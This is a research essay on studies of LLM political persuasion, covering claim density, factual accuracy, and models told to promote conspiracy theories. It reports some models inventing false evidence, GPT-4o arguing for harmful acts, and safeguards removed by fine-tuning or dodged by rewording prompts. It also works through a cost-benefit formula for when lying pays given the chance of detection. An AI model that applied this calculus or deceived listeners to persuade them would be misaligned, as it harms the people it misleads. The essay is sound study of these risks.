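OpenAI could run a version of this experiment more easily than anyone outside the company. It says it often tests many small training adjustments separately before combining them into one update, so it has probably had versions of GPT-4o that differ in a single step. It would also need to test the adjustments together, because the changes in the April update had each looked beneficial individually, and the company's early assessment was that they caused the problem in combination.

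## What models of late 2025 and 2026 show in political conversations

*The levers of political persuasion* tested only models released before April 2025. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute concluded from that experiment that more persuasive models made more inaccurate claims, and that optimising models for persuasion may make them less truthful. Experiments with later models complicate this conclusion. Accuracy still varies widely between models, but a prompt that calls for more facts makes some models more persuasive and others less persuasive.

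The trade-off described in the earlier experiment occurs only if making more claims makes a model both more persuasive and less accurate. If either effect is absent in a particular model, that model can be at its most persuasive without being at its least accurate.

### Six models against human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, three of them on British politics. They measured persuasion the same way as in the earlier experiment. The ten policies included keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s.

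The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4.20 from xAI. In the political studies, all of them received the information prompt, and their persuasive effect was about 13 points. The effect was 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had even chosen the policies, and the researchers had paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

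Thirteen points is less than the 15.5 that GPT-4.5 reached with an information prompt in spring 2025. The two experiments used different issues, so this doesn't mean that newer models are less persuasive, but it also gives no sign that they are much more persuasive. The newer models made about 37 claims per conversation, slightly more than Grok-3 made with an information prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran an automated fact-check on every persuader's messages and reported that accuracy "varied widely". Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The main text doesn't name these models or give their accuracy rates.

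The most important figure is the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which the article describes as consistently the best-performing model. In *Import AI 462*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports the study's ranking, in which Opus 4.1 and 4.6 are the strongest persuaders, ahead of the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Among OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025, the more persuasive ones were less accurate. The main text doesn't show whether this pattern extended to the best persuader of 2026, because it doesn't establish whether Opus 4.6 was one of the more accurate models or one of the less accurate ones.

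A model more accurate than the debaters would probably still tell its listeners more falsehoods, because it would make many more claims. The debaters made about 3 claims per conversation. If 80% of those were accurate, the average listener would hear 0.6 false claims, and a model that made 37 claims would need to be more than 98% accurate to make as few. At 90% accuracy, it would make 3.7 false claims and 33 true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the net effect on the public depends on how truthful the models are compared with the persuasion they replace, since much political advocacy is selective or misleading.

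### Accuracy differences in election conversations

More detailed figures exist for somewhat older models. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had models campaign for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. (Hause Lin is not the Lin of *TruthfulQA*.) A model with web access from the search company Perplexity scored the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. The paper reports averages of these scores and applies no cut-off, so its figures are not comparable with the accuracy rates in the British experiments.

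The American experiment used a system that combined GPT-4o with a Perplexity model. To find out whether other models would have been similarly accurate, the researchers took the opening statements of 400 participants and had 12 other models write a first reply to each. The supplement's text gives scores for the best four and the worst two:

| System | Average accuracy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Perplexity (used in the experiment) | 66 |
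| Qwen2.5-72b | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 40 |
| Llama3.3-70b | 38 |

Qwen2.5-72b and Llama3.3-70b have almost the same number of parameters, but their scores differ by 24 points. Earlier models from the same families, Qwen1.5-72B and Llama3-70B, were 74% and 73% accurate after researchers gave them identical conversational training. The comparison is loose because the versions and the scoring differ, but it suggests that the gap comes largely from Alibaba's and Meta's post-training.

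GPT-4o scored 12 points higher when combined with Perplexity's model than alone. Access to current information may have prevented some errors. But Perplexity also made the model that checked the claims, and a checker that used similar search results would naturally rate claims from Perplexity's search as accurate.

The side a model had to argue for affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Across the 12 models, replies in favour of Donald Trump scored about 49 points lower than those in favour of Kamala Harris. In full conversations the gap was smaller, at 22.5 points, mainly because the messages for Trump became more accurate as the conversation went on. Lin and colleagues tested whether the checker was politically biased by showing 80 of its verdicts from the original experiment to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, these raters agreed with every verdict.

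The choice of model mattered much less in the other two countries. In Canada, GPT's average score was 81, DeepSeek's was 2.4 points lower, and Llama's was 1.4 points higher. In Poland, DeepSeek scored 1.2 points below GPT, a difference that could be due to chance. These scores come from whole conversations. The comparison of 12 models used only first replies, which were the least accurate part of the American conversations, so a ranking based on them may exaggerate how much models differ over a full conversation.

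### Claims and persuasion in the British study

Persuasion looks strongly linked to the number of claims in the 2026 British study. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average number of claims and persuasive effect for each group of human persuaders and each model version. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the relationship was about equally close among humans and among models. When the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, the models no longer had a clear advantage over humans.

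Some of the models had to match the debaters' pace by keeping their replies to about 51 words and waiting about 92 seconds before sending them. The number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment.

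The restrictions made the models less persuasive in this experiment, but the effect of the missing claims can't be separated from the effect of writing less. An unrestricted model wrote six or seven replies of nearly 300 words each, or about 1,900 words in total, while a restricted one wrote about 330 words in total. The restricted models therefore also had less room for explanations and answers to objections. They made claims more often, about one every 27 words, compared with one every 52 words for the unrestricted models.

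The debaters' results also suggest that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. Before the second study, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 4.6 claims per conversation, up from 3. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between them and the restricted models was then 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), although the models made more than twice as many claims. So the debaters' individual claims, or the rest of what they wrote, must have been more persuasive than the models'.

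Changing what people do may also require different information from changing what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to take political action. In their fourth study, they therefore told Claude Opus 4.6 to focus on what a donation to the charity Save the Children would achieve. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 17 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6 pence. The choice of facts probably mattered as well as the number, but the study didn't compare this prompt with one that asked for information in general.

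### A prompt that helped Claude and hurt GPT-5

Giving the same model two prompts, only one of which asks for facts, tests the first link more directly. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, did this in two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. They used the information prompt from *The levers of political persuasion* and a prompt that only told the model to persuade.

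The conversations were about raising the American federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In the August 2025 experiment, the models argued against the wage increase and for the tuition policy. In November, they always argued against the participant's existing view. A placebo group watched an unrelated video or, because of a technical fault in part of the August experiment, saw a blank page.

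Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues mainly report the increase in the share of people who took the model's side, relative to the placebo group. They also report the average shift on the scale. Neither measure is directly comparable with the persuasive effects on the 100-point scale in the British studies.

| Experiment | Model | People won over, plain prompt (points) | People won over, information prompt (points) | Average shift, plain prompt | Average shift, information prompt |
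|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| August | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| August | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| November | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| November | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
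| November | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The information prompt nearly halved the number of people GPT-5 won over and increased the number for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about a sixth. The GPT-5 result is more solid because the drop appeared for both issues and both sides. It was largest when GPT-5 argued for a higher minimum wage, where the effect fell from 28.4 points to 6.4. Claude won over more people on the minimum wage but slightly fewer on immigration, although the average shift it produced on the five-point scale increased in all four cases.

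Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt had no overall advantage, but the average shifts in the last two columns suggest that its effect differed by company. The prompt increased the shift for the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI in both experiments, and reduced it for both OpenAI models. Some of the increases are small enough to be due to chance, but chance alone would be fairly unlikely to produce six increases out of six. On this measure, the first link held for the models from those three companies but not for OpenAI's.

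### Why GPT-5 lost ground

GPT-5 followed the information prompt. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated how prominently the persuader used each of ten strategies in 4,790 conversations from the November experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5's average rating for named sources, evidence and numbers rose from 1.8 with the plain prompt to 4.8 with the information prompt. Claude's rose from 2.3 to 4.6. Refusals don't explain GPT-5's loss either, because the compliance rate was close to 100% and the only recorded refusal in November came from Claude.

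But with the information prompt, GPT-5 also asked people fewer questions about their situation (its rating fell from 4.0 to 2.8), urged them to take action less often (1.8 to 1.2) and acknowledged uncertainty and drawbacks more often (3.1 to 3.6). Claude changed in the same ways, but less. Perhaps GPT-5 advocated less and gave something closer to a balanced briefing, which would be less persuasive however many sources it cited.

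Chen and colleagues also compared the ratings for each strategy with attitude change across all the conversations. An extra rating point for sources and numbers was associated with a change of only 0.007 on the five-point scale (interval −0.013 to 0.026), while an extra point for calls to action was associated with a change of 0.379. Multiplying 0.379 by the fall in GPT-5's rating for calls to action gives a predicted loss of 0.23, close to the actual loss of 0.24.

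The match is probably misleading. A model is more likely to suggest phoning a state representative once the other person has changed their mind, so the change may have caused the call to action. Argumentative replies went with less attitude change, but perhaps because models argue more with people who resist. Chen and colleagues caution against a causal reading for reasons like these.

The near-zero result for sources and numbers is also weaker evidence against the first link than it may seem. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both averaged above 4.8 out of 5 with the information prompt, so the scale could hardly distinguish a conversation with ten statistics from one with forty. The ratings also measure how prominent the evidence was, whereas the British studies counted claims. The result from the two prompts is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the prompts at random.

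### Reconciling the two sets of results

All the models that argued about politics in the 2026 British study had the information prompt, so the study can't show how persuasive GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would have been without it. The study found a close relationship between the number of claims and persuasion by comparing people with models, models with each other, and restricted models with unrestricted ones. That relationship can hold across all of these groups even if asking one particular model for more facts makes it less persuasive.

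The relationship is also between group averages, and averaging over about a thousand conversations removes most of the variation that comes from the listener's personality and mood. Claims could therefore account for 89% of the variation between groups and still predict poorly how far any one person's opinion will move.

The American conversations were also shorter. The survey moved people on after 500 seconds, or just over 8 minutes, while a typical British conversation lasted 14 minutes. In November, the models wrote a median of 757 words, less than half the roughly 1,900 words of the unrestricted models in Britain. GPT-5 wrote the most, at 1,096 words, and the people talking to it wrote the least, at 50. With the information prompt, GPT-5 may have had too few turns to answer objections before time ran out, if replies full of statistics take longer to write and read. This is a guess, because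 the published word counts combine the two prompts.

People may have fewer new facts to learn about familiar issues. The minimum wage and immigration have been prominent in American politics for years, so many participants had probably heard the main statistics. The debaters in the British study chose policies on which they expected to be persuasive, which may have favoured policies with good evidence to present.

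OpenAI's models do not always become less persuasive when told to use facts. In *The levers of political persuasion*, the information prompt made both GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 release of GPT-4o more persuasive. Either OpenAI's later post-training changed how its models respond to this prompt, or the prompt works less well in short American conversations. GPT-4.1 came out weeks after the March release of GPT-4o but became less persuasive with the prompt, so the difference in setting is at least as plausible an explanation as a change over time.

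The prompt could also affect which model seems most persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over nearly twice as many people as GPT-5 with the information prompt, but GPT-5 was ahead with the plain prompt. In the political studies, the British ranking that puts Claude first is based only on the information prompt, and OpenAI's models might have come closer with a different one. An experiment could test this by giving both prompts to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 14-minute conversations.

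### When extra claims lower accuracy

The second link is about the accuracy of the claims a model adds. Suppose a model makes *n* claims with an accuracy rate of *a*, and a prompt leads it to add *m* claims with an accuracy rate of *b*. Its new accuracy rate is:

(*n* × *a* + *m* × *b*) / (*n* + *m*)

The accuracy rate falls only if the added claims are less accurate than the others (*b* is lower than *a*), which happens when the model has to use facts it recalls less reliably or when it guesses more often. If they are equally accurate, the number of false claims rises but the accuracy rate stays the same.

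In the Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues told some models to avoid facts and evidence, and the average accuracy score fell by 4.7 points. Conversations in favour of Pierre Poilievre also became less persuasive. They raised the share of people who would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with the ordinary prompt, but by only 2.5 when the model was told to avoid facts. For Mark Carney, the instruction made no clear difference to voting intentions. In Poland, it had no clear effect on accuracy or voting intentions.

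A ban on facts may lower the accuracy score because it leaves a model with sweeping statements about a candidate's character or record, which a checker can easily mark down. The score covers whole messages, including their interpretations, so a lower score doesn't mean the remaining factual claims were less accurate. Chen and colleagues also point out that forbidding facts, unlike simply not asking for them, may make a model perform worse in general.

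The topic can also affect persuasion and accuracy in the same direction. In the American election experiment, messages about the candidates' policies were more accurate than messages about their personalities. They were also more persuasive, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

The effect of asking for facts differed between models. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o became more persuasive and much less accurate. Grok-3 lost even more accuracy and gained less persuasiveness. In the American experiment, GPT-5 was most persuasive with the plain prompt, when it seldom used sources or numbers. Someone who wanted to persuade as many people as possible with GPT-5 would have had no reason to ask for more facts, and so would probably have spread fewer false claims.

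Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more persuasive with the information prompt, so someone choosing the more persuasive prompt would have asked it for more facts. The effect on its accuracy would depend on how reliable the added claims were, which an experiment that measures only persuasion can't show. The fact-check in the British study covers Claude Opus 4.6 only with the information prompt. To measure the trade-off for Claude, researchers would also need its accuracy rate and claim density with the plain prompt.

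## Why some models refuse to argue with false claims

Models in the political experiments hardly ever refused to argue, perhaps because a persuader can find facts to support either side of most policies. A model told to argue that the Moon landings were staged has far fewer facts to use. It can invent evidence, present facts misleadingly, or disobey.

Asking a model to argue for a false conclusion helps to separate its willingness to make false claims from its ability to avoid them, especially if researchers change only the instructions, because new instructions add no knowledge. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that about 23% of GPT-4o's claims in support of conspiracy theories were false when it was allowed to invent evidence, but only 6% when it had to be truthful, so it could have avoided most of the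 false claims.

### Four models told to promote a conspiracy theory

Study 4 of the same paper compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each of its 1,272 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, because firm believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. They randomly assigned each person to one of the four models, which argued for or against the theory.

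All four models had their normal safeguards. The prompt told them to argue as compellingly as they could, like a confident expert, and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence, whichever side they argued. The median conversation lasted just under ten minutes, and the models wrote about 2,600 words on average. Participants then rated their confidence again and had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected any false claims.

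These are the results for models told to argue for the theory:

| Model | Compliance rate | False claims | Change in belief (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 | −17.4 to −10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | 19.9 to 26.4 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | 17.2 to 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | 11.1 to 21.2 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in 15.6%. People who talked to it came to believe the theory less, although it was instructed to make them believe it more. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study, so the last row combines results from both versions.

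A claim counts as false here if a Perplexity model with web access scored it below 40 out of 100. The rate covers only specific, checkable claims that supported the side the model was told to take. The British political studies counted every checkable claim and rated it inaccurate at 50 or below. Their models also had no permission to invent evidence, and about nine in ten of the conspiracy theories used here were themselves false. Claude's 41% therefore can't be compared with the 30% of GPT-4.5's claims that were rated inaccurate in the British studies.

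The changes in belief also can't be compared directly with the British persuasive effects, because Study 4 had no control group. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic.

### Similar capability, very different rates

Gemini 3 Pro's share of false claims was about 25 times as high as GPT-5.2's, although the two models were released within about a month of each other and were both among the most capable available. General capability therefore probably doesn't determine how often a model makes false claims when it tries to persuade.

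The factor of 25 exaggerates the difference in how the models argue, because GPT-5.2 mostly didn't argue for the theory. Among the three models that usually complied, Gemini's rate was a little over twice Claude's. In a conversation with 15 supporting claims, which is within the usual range, a listener would hear about 6 false claims from Claude and about 13 from Gemini.

The study didn't ask the models whether they knew their claims were false, so it can't show how many were deliberate inventions. Ignorance alone probably doesn't explain a rate above 80%, given that the prompt allowed invention. A habit of guessing may have contributed to Gemini's rate, since Gemini 3 Pro also guessed often in factual quizzes.

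### What GPT-5.2's low rate can show

GPT-5.2 seldom promoted conspiracy theories, so its 3.6% is not evidence that a model can promote them accurately. When a model argues against a theory, the few claims it makes in support are probably mostly concessions, which tend to be true. For example, it might grant that the CIA once ran secret drug experiments, and then explain why this proves nothing about the theory.

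The published figures allow a rough upper limit on GPT-5.2's rate when it did comply. Suppose that all of its false claims came from the 21.4% of conversations in which it complied, and that these conversations contained 21.4% of its supporting claims. The share of false claims in them would be:

3.6% / 0.214 ≈ 17%

The true figure is probably lower, because a model that argues for a theory should make more supporting claims than one that argues against it. So GPT-5.2 seems to have made a smaller share of false claims than Claude even when it complied. But it may have complied mainly for the more plausible theories. Participants chose theories ranging from a faked Moon landing to a laboratory origin for COVID-19, and true evidence is easier to find for some than for others. The paper also doesn't report how much GPT-5.2 changed people's beliefs when it complied, so it's unclear whether its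 more accurate arguments persuaded them.

### How refusals change averages

If *c* is the compliance rate, the average change in belief is:

*c* × (change when the model complies) + (1 − *c*) × (change when it does not)

If a model complies 80% of the time and raises belief by 20 points when it does, its average effect is 16 points, assuming its refusals change nobody's mind. If it argues the other side instead of refusing and lowers belief by 14 points, as GPT-4o did on average when it disobeyed in one of the earlier studies, the average effect is about 13 points. The model is equally persuasive in both cases when it complies.

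Averages across models can be misleading. The four models in Study 4 raised belief by about 12 points on average, but no individual model had an effect close to that. Without GPT-5.2, the average is 20 points.

Refusals had an even larger effect on the results for social media. Participants wrote a mock post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Public support rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and fell by 21 points with GPT-5.2.

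Across all conversations, arguing against a theory changed people's posts 28 times as much as arguing for it. When Costello and colleagues counted only conversations where the model followed its instructions, the ratio was about three. Most of the apparent advantage for debunking therefore came from models not following instructions, but some remained. The researchers suggest people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation.

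The average should include refusals when it is used to estimate what a propagandist could achieve with GPT-5.2 as released, because the propagandist would run into them too. It should exclude them when it is used to estimate how well the model argues, but this could make the estimate too high, because a model may refuse to defend the most absurd theories and agree to defend the more credible ones, which are easier to argue for.

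### Whether fewer false claims persuaded better

Among the three models that usually complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and persuaded people most, while Gemini made the largest share and persuaded them least. This fits the third British study, in which inaccurate claims were associated with almost no extra persuasion. However, three models would be in this order by chance one time in six.

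Claude and Grok also differed by only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance, even though Grok's share of false claims was twice as large. The pattern therefore depends mainly on Gemini, which trailed Claude by 7.1 points. Judging by the published intervals, the true gap could be about 1 to 13 points. Some of the gap comes from refusals. Assuming that conversations in which a model disobeyed lowered belief by 14 points, Claude raised belief by about 24 points when it complied and Gemini by about 20, which reduces the gap to about 4.

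When the models argued against the theory, Gemini lowered belief by 25.3 points, compared with 18.5 for Grok and 17.1 for Claude, so it was not a weak persuader in general. Its invented claims may have been less convincing than Claude's mixture of true and false ones, but the models differ in many other ways. A better test would vary how much one model is told to invent. Claude was hardly honest, since two in five of its supporting claims were false.

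### How willingness varies with the topic

To judge compliance, Costello's team used the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced this test, which measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. It has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful, such as torture. GPT-4o plays a person who doubts the statement, and the model being tested is asked to persuade that person. Another instance of GPT-4o judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion, while GPT-4o-mini identifies refusals. Because no human hears the arguments, researchers can include topics that would be unethical to test on people.

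Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the automated judge agreed with their majority 84% of the time. The sample left out open refusals, which are easy to recognise. Agreement was lowest for the harmful acts, at 77%. On those topics, GPT-4o's attempt rate also ranged from 56% to 74% depending on which models acted as the judge and the listener.

In 2025, every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. Most also did so on nearly all the conspiracy theories, and only a few, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused some of them. The models differed most on the harmful acts. o3 almost always refused, while GPT-4o tried to persuade in 59 of 100 cases. Yet when Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safety training evidently covered helping with these acts but had not carried over to persuading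 somebody else to commit them.

Newer models are not consistently more or less willing to argue for false or harmful claims. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the harmful acts, but refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and undermining human control. Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly everything, including the harmful acts, which its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, argued for 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro argued for the harmful acts about 90% of the time at the low reasoning setting and 25% at the high one, whereas the setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

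Outside pressure may have influenced the companies. FAR.AI, the research organisation where several of the evaluation's designers work, reported its 2025 results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro then made far fewer attempts at harmful persuasion. The timing doesn't prove that the reports caused the decline, and Google's next major model reversed it.

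People can also get around refusals by using a model that rarely refuses or by removing a model's safeguards. Begmuratov repeated part of the evaluation with four open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that they argued for 85% to 100% of the conspiracy theories. After Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused, even when the topic was a harmful act.

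### What OpenAI has said about GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 came out about a month after GPT-5.1, yet it failed to comply in almost 79% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a conspiracy theory. OpenAI may have changed something between the two releases, or the prompts may explain the difference. Study 4 explicitly allowed invented evidence, which could have made GPT-5.2 less likely to comply. But permission to lie doesn't have that effect on every model, since Claude Opus 4.6 complied 97% of the time with the same prompt. Researchers could settle this by giving both prompts to both OpenAI models.

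OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2, gives no sign of a relevant change. It describes the safety measures as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and its short account of the training includes nothing specific to persuasion. Its deception tests check whether a model misrepresents its own reasoning or actions, for example by lying about what a tool returned. This is different from misleading a listener on a developer's orders.

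One of those tests suggests that GPT-5.2 doesn't generally avoid making things up. When a question referred to a missing image, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer. OpenAI attributes this partly to prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer, which the model followed instead of saying that it couldn't see the image. In Study 4, by contrast, GPT-5.2 usually didn't follow its instructions.

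OpenAI's published rules for its models don't clearly predict this either. The *Model Spec* (2025), in the version from six weeks before GPT-5.2, prohibits lying by default, but developers can override this with an explicit instruction, and the prompt in Study 4 contained one. The rules also permit most persuasion on request. A stricter rule, which developers can't override, forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person. This rule could explain some refusals, since many conspiracy theories are political. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 argued with individual Americans about the minimum wage and immigration in almost every conversation where it was told to.

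OpenAI's models have become better at following these rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested them on 596 prompts and found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, the reasoning version of GPT-5 89%, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 87%. The improvement may have contributed to GPT-5.2's refusals, but because the rules let developers order a lie, following them more closely could equally have made it more willing to promote the theories. The prompts were also simple, everyday requests rather than attempts to misuse the model.

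### Whether later models still refuse

OpenAI's later documentation doesn't establish whether the behaviour lasted. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI again reported tests for the kinds of deception it had described for GPT-5. Two outside tests of GPT-5.5 are more relevant, but they produced very different refusal rates.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) had ten models write posts supporting 540 fabricated claims. Eight of them, including GPT-5.5, never refused. Claude Opus 5 refused 0.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 2.4%. However, a model may fail to recognise a newly invented claim as false, whereas the falsehood of a famous conspiracy theory is well documented. GPT-5.5 might therefore refuse to argue that the Moon landings were staged, even though it wrote all 540 posts.

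*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models for rhetorical tricks that avoid answering a claim, such as changing the subject or attacking the speaker. GPT-5.5 refused 53% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47%, while Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never refused. Whether the claim was true made little difference. Averaged over models and wordings, refusal rates for the 80 claims ranged only from 19% to 30%. However, rewording the request could take GPT-5.5 from almost never refusing to almost always refusing.

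GPT-5.2's result should be treated with caution because it comes from a single prompt. The model may have disobeyed because it recognised the theories as false, or because the permission to invent evidence made the request look like misuse. In the second case, a propagandist might get much more help by leaving that permission out. Repeating Study 4 with several wordings, and with true as well as false theories, could separate the two explanations and show whether OpenAI's later models behave the same way.

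## Will more capable persuaders find true arguments or better false ones?

Gemini 3 Pro has far more knowledge than the models of 2023, yet almost nine in ten of the claims it made in support of conspiracy theories were false. More knowledge evidently doesn't make a model accurate when it is allowed to invent evidence. Whether later models will find true arguments or better false ones depends on why they make false claims and how much those claims help them persuade.

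### Ignorance, indifference and strategy

A model may make a false claim because it lacks the correct information. For example, it may give the wrong number of burglaries for a county, and would give the same wrong number in a quiz. Such errors should become rarer as models learn more. Among the chat-tuned models, larger ones were more accurate, which fits this. The errors may not disappear, because a model with more knowledge can also make more obscure claims.

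A model may also be indifferent to the truth. It may be able to tell that a figure is doubtful but use it anyway, because nothing in its training or instructions gives it a reason not to. However capable the model is, these errors become more common if training rewards confident detail and less common if it penalises mistakes.

A model may also make a false claim because it persuades better than anything true the model could say. The model doesn't have to plan this, since training that rewards persuasion reinforces whatever persuades. These strategic errors should persist wherever they make the model more persuasive. A more capable model should also be better at judging when a false claim will help, so it might make fewer of them and save them for when they help most. Its accuracy rate could then rise while each remaining false claim did more damage.

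Any of these causes could produce the same false sentence, but they should leave different patterns. In Study 2 of their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues let GPT-4o invent evidence whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. About 23% of its supporting claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with only 4.5% when it argued against one. A model that was merely indifferent to the truth should have been careless on both sides. GPT-4o seems to have invented evidence mainly where true evidence was scarce, which looks more like strategy. Imitation could produce the same pattern, though, because text that promotes a conspiracy theory usually repeats its falsehoods.

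### What the freedom to lie is worth

Suppose a persuader always picks the claim with the highest expected effect, after allowing for the risk that the listener catches a falsehood. Then:

best effect using any claim ≥ best effect using only true claims

A persuader who is free to lie can do at least as well as one limited to true claims, because they can still tell the truth whenever it works better. We can't infer from this how large the advantage is, and there is no advantage if the most persuasive claim available is true.

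The argument holds only if the persuader can recognise its best claim. A model that judges badly might do worse with more options, for example by inventing a statistic when it had a better true one. The argument also requires that listeners react to a claim the same way whether or not they know the persuader is free to lie. If they know it can't lie, they may trust it more, and the restriction could make it more persuasive.

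Economists study this second problem with signalling games, in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and chooses what to tell them. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) distinguishes games in which lying carries no penalty and can't be detected, games in which it carries a penalty but still can't be detected, and games in which the receiver detects it with some probability. *Truth and Deception* (2026) finds that a higher penalty for lying makes the sender slant its message less once each side has adjusted to the other. These results apply to receivers who understand the sender's incentives and allow for them, which is harder for people chatting with a model whose aim is hidden from them.

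A simple example shows how detection affects the choice. Say a true claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion, close to the British estimate for an average claim. A false one adds 0.35 if nobody notices and costs 1 point if the listener catches it. These last two figures are invented. If *d* is the chance of detection, the false claim is worth on average:

(1 − *d*) × 0.35 − *d* × 1

At 5% detection this comes to 0.28, so the persuader should tell the truth. At 1% it comes to 0.34, and lying pays. The two options are equal at a detection rate of about 3.7%. In general, the break-even rate is:

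(value of false claim − value of true claim) / (value of false claim + cost if caught)

How much a persuader loses when a lie is exposed depends heavily on the situation. If one exposed lie ruined the whole conversation and lost the persuader 10 points, lying would help on balance only at a detection rate below about 0.5%. A propagandist who talks to each stranger once has less to lose than a company that wants people to keep using its chatbot.

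Greater capability could change every number in the example. If it doubled the value of both claims but left the penalty for being caught unchanged, the break-even detection rate would rise from 3.7% to 5.9%, so lying would be worthwhile at a somewhat higher risk of detection. If it improved only the true claim, to 0.35 or more, lying would never be worthwhile. More capable models are therefore more truthful only if their true arguments improve enough to match their false ones, or if detection becomes more likely or more heavily penalized.

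### Listeners rarely notice

People rarely seem to notice when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. In their 2026 study comparing models with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

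The 0.05 is a correlation, not a detection rate, so it can't go straight into the formula. Someone might notice one wrong figure among 37 claims and assume it was an honest mistake. But if people regularly caught false claims and minded them, persuaders who made more of them should have aroused noticeably more suspicion.

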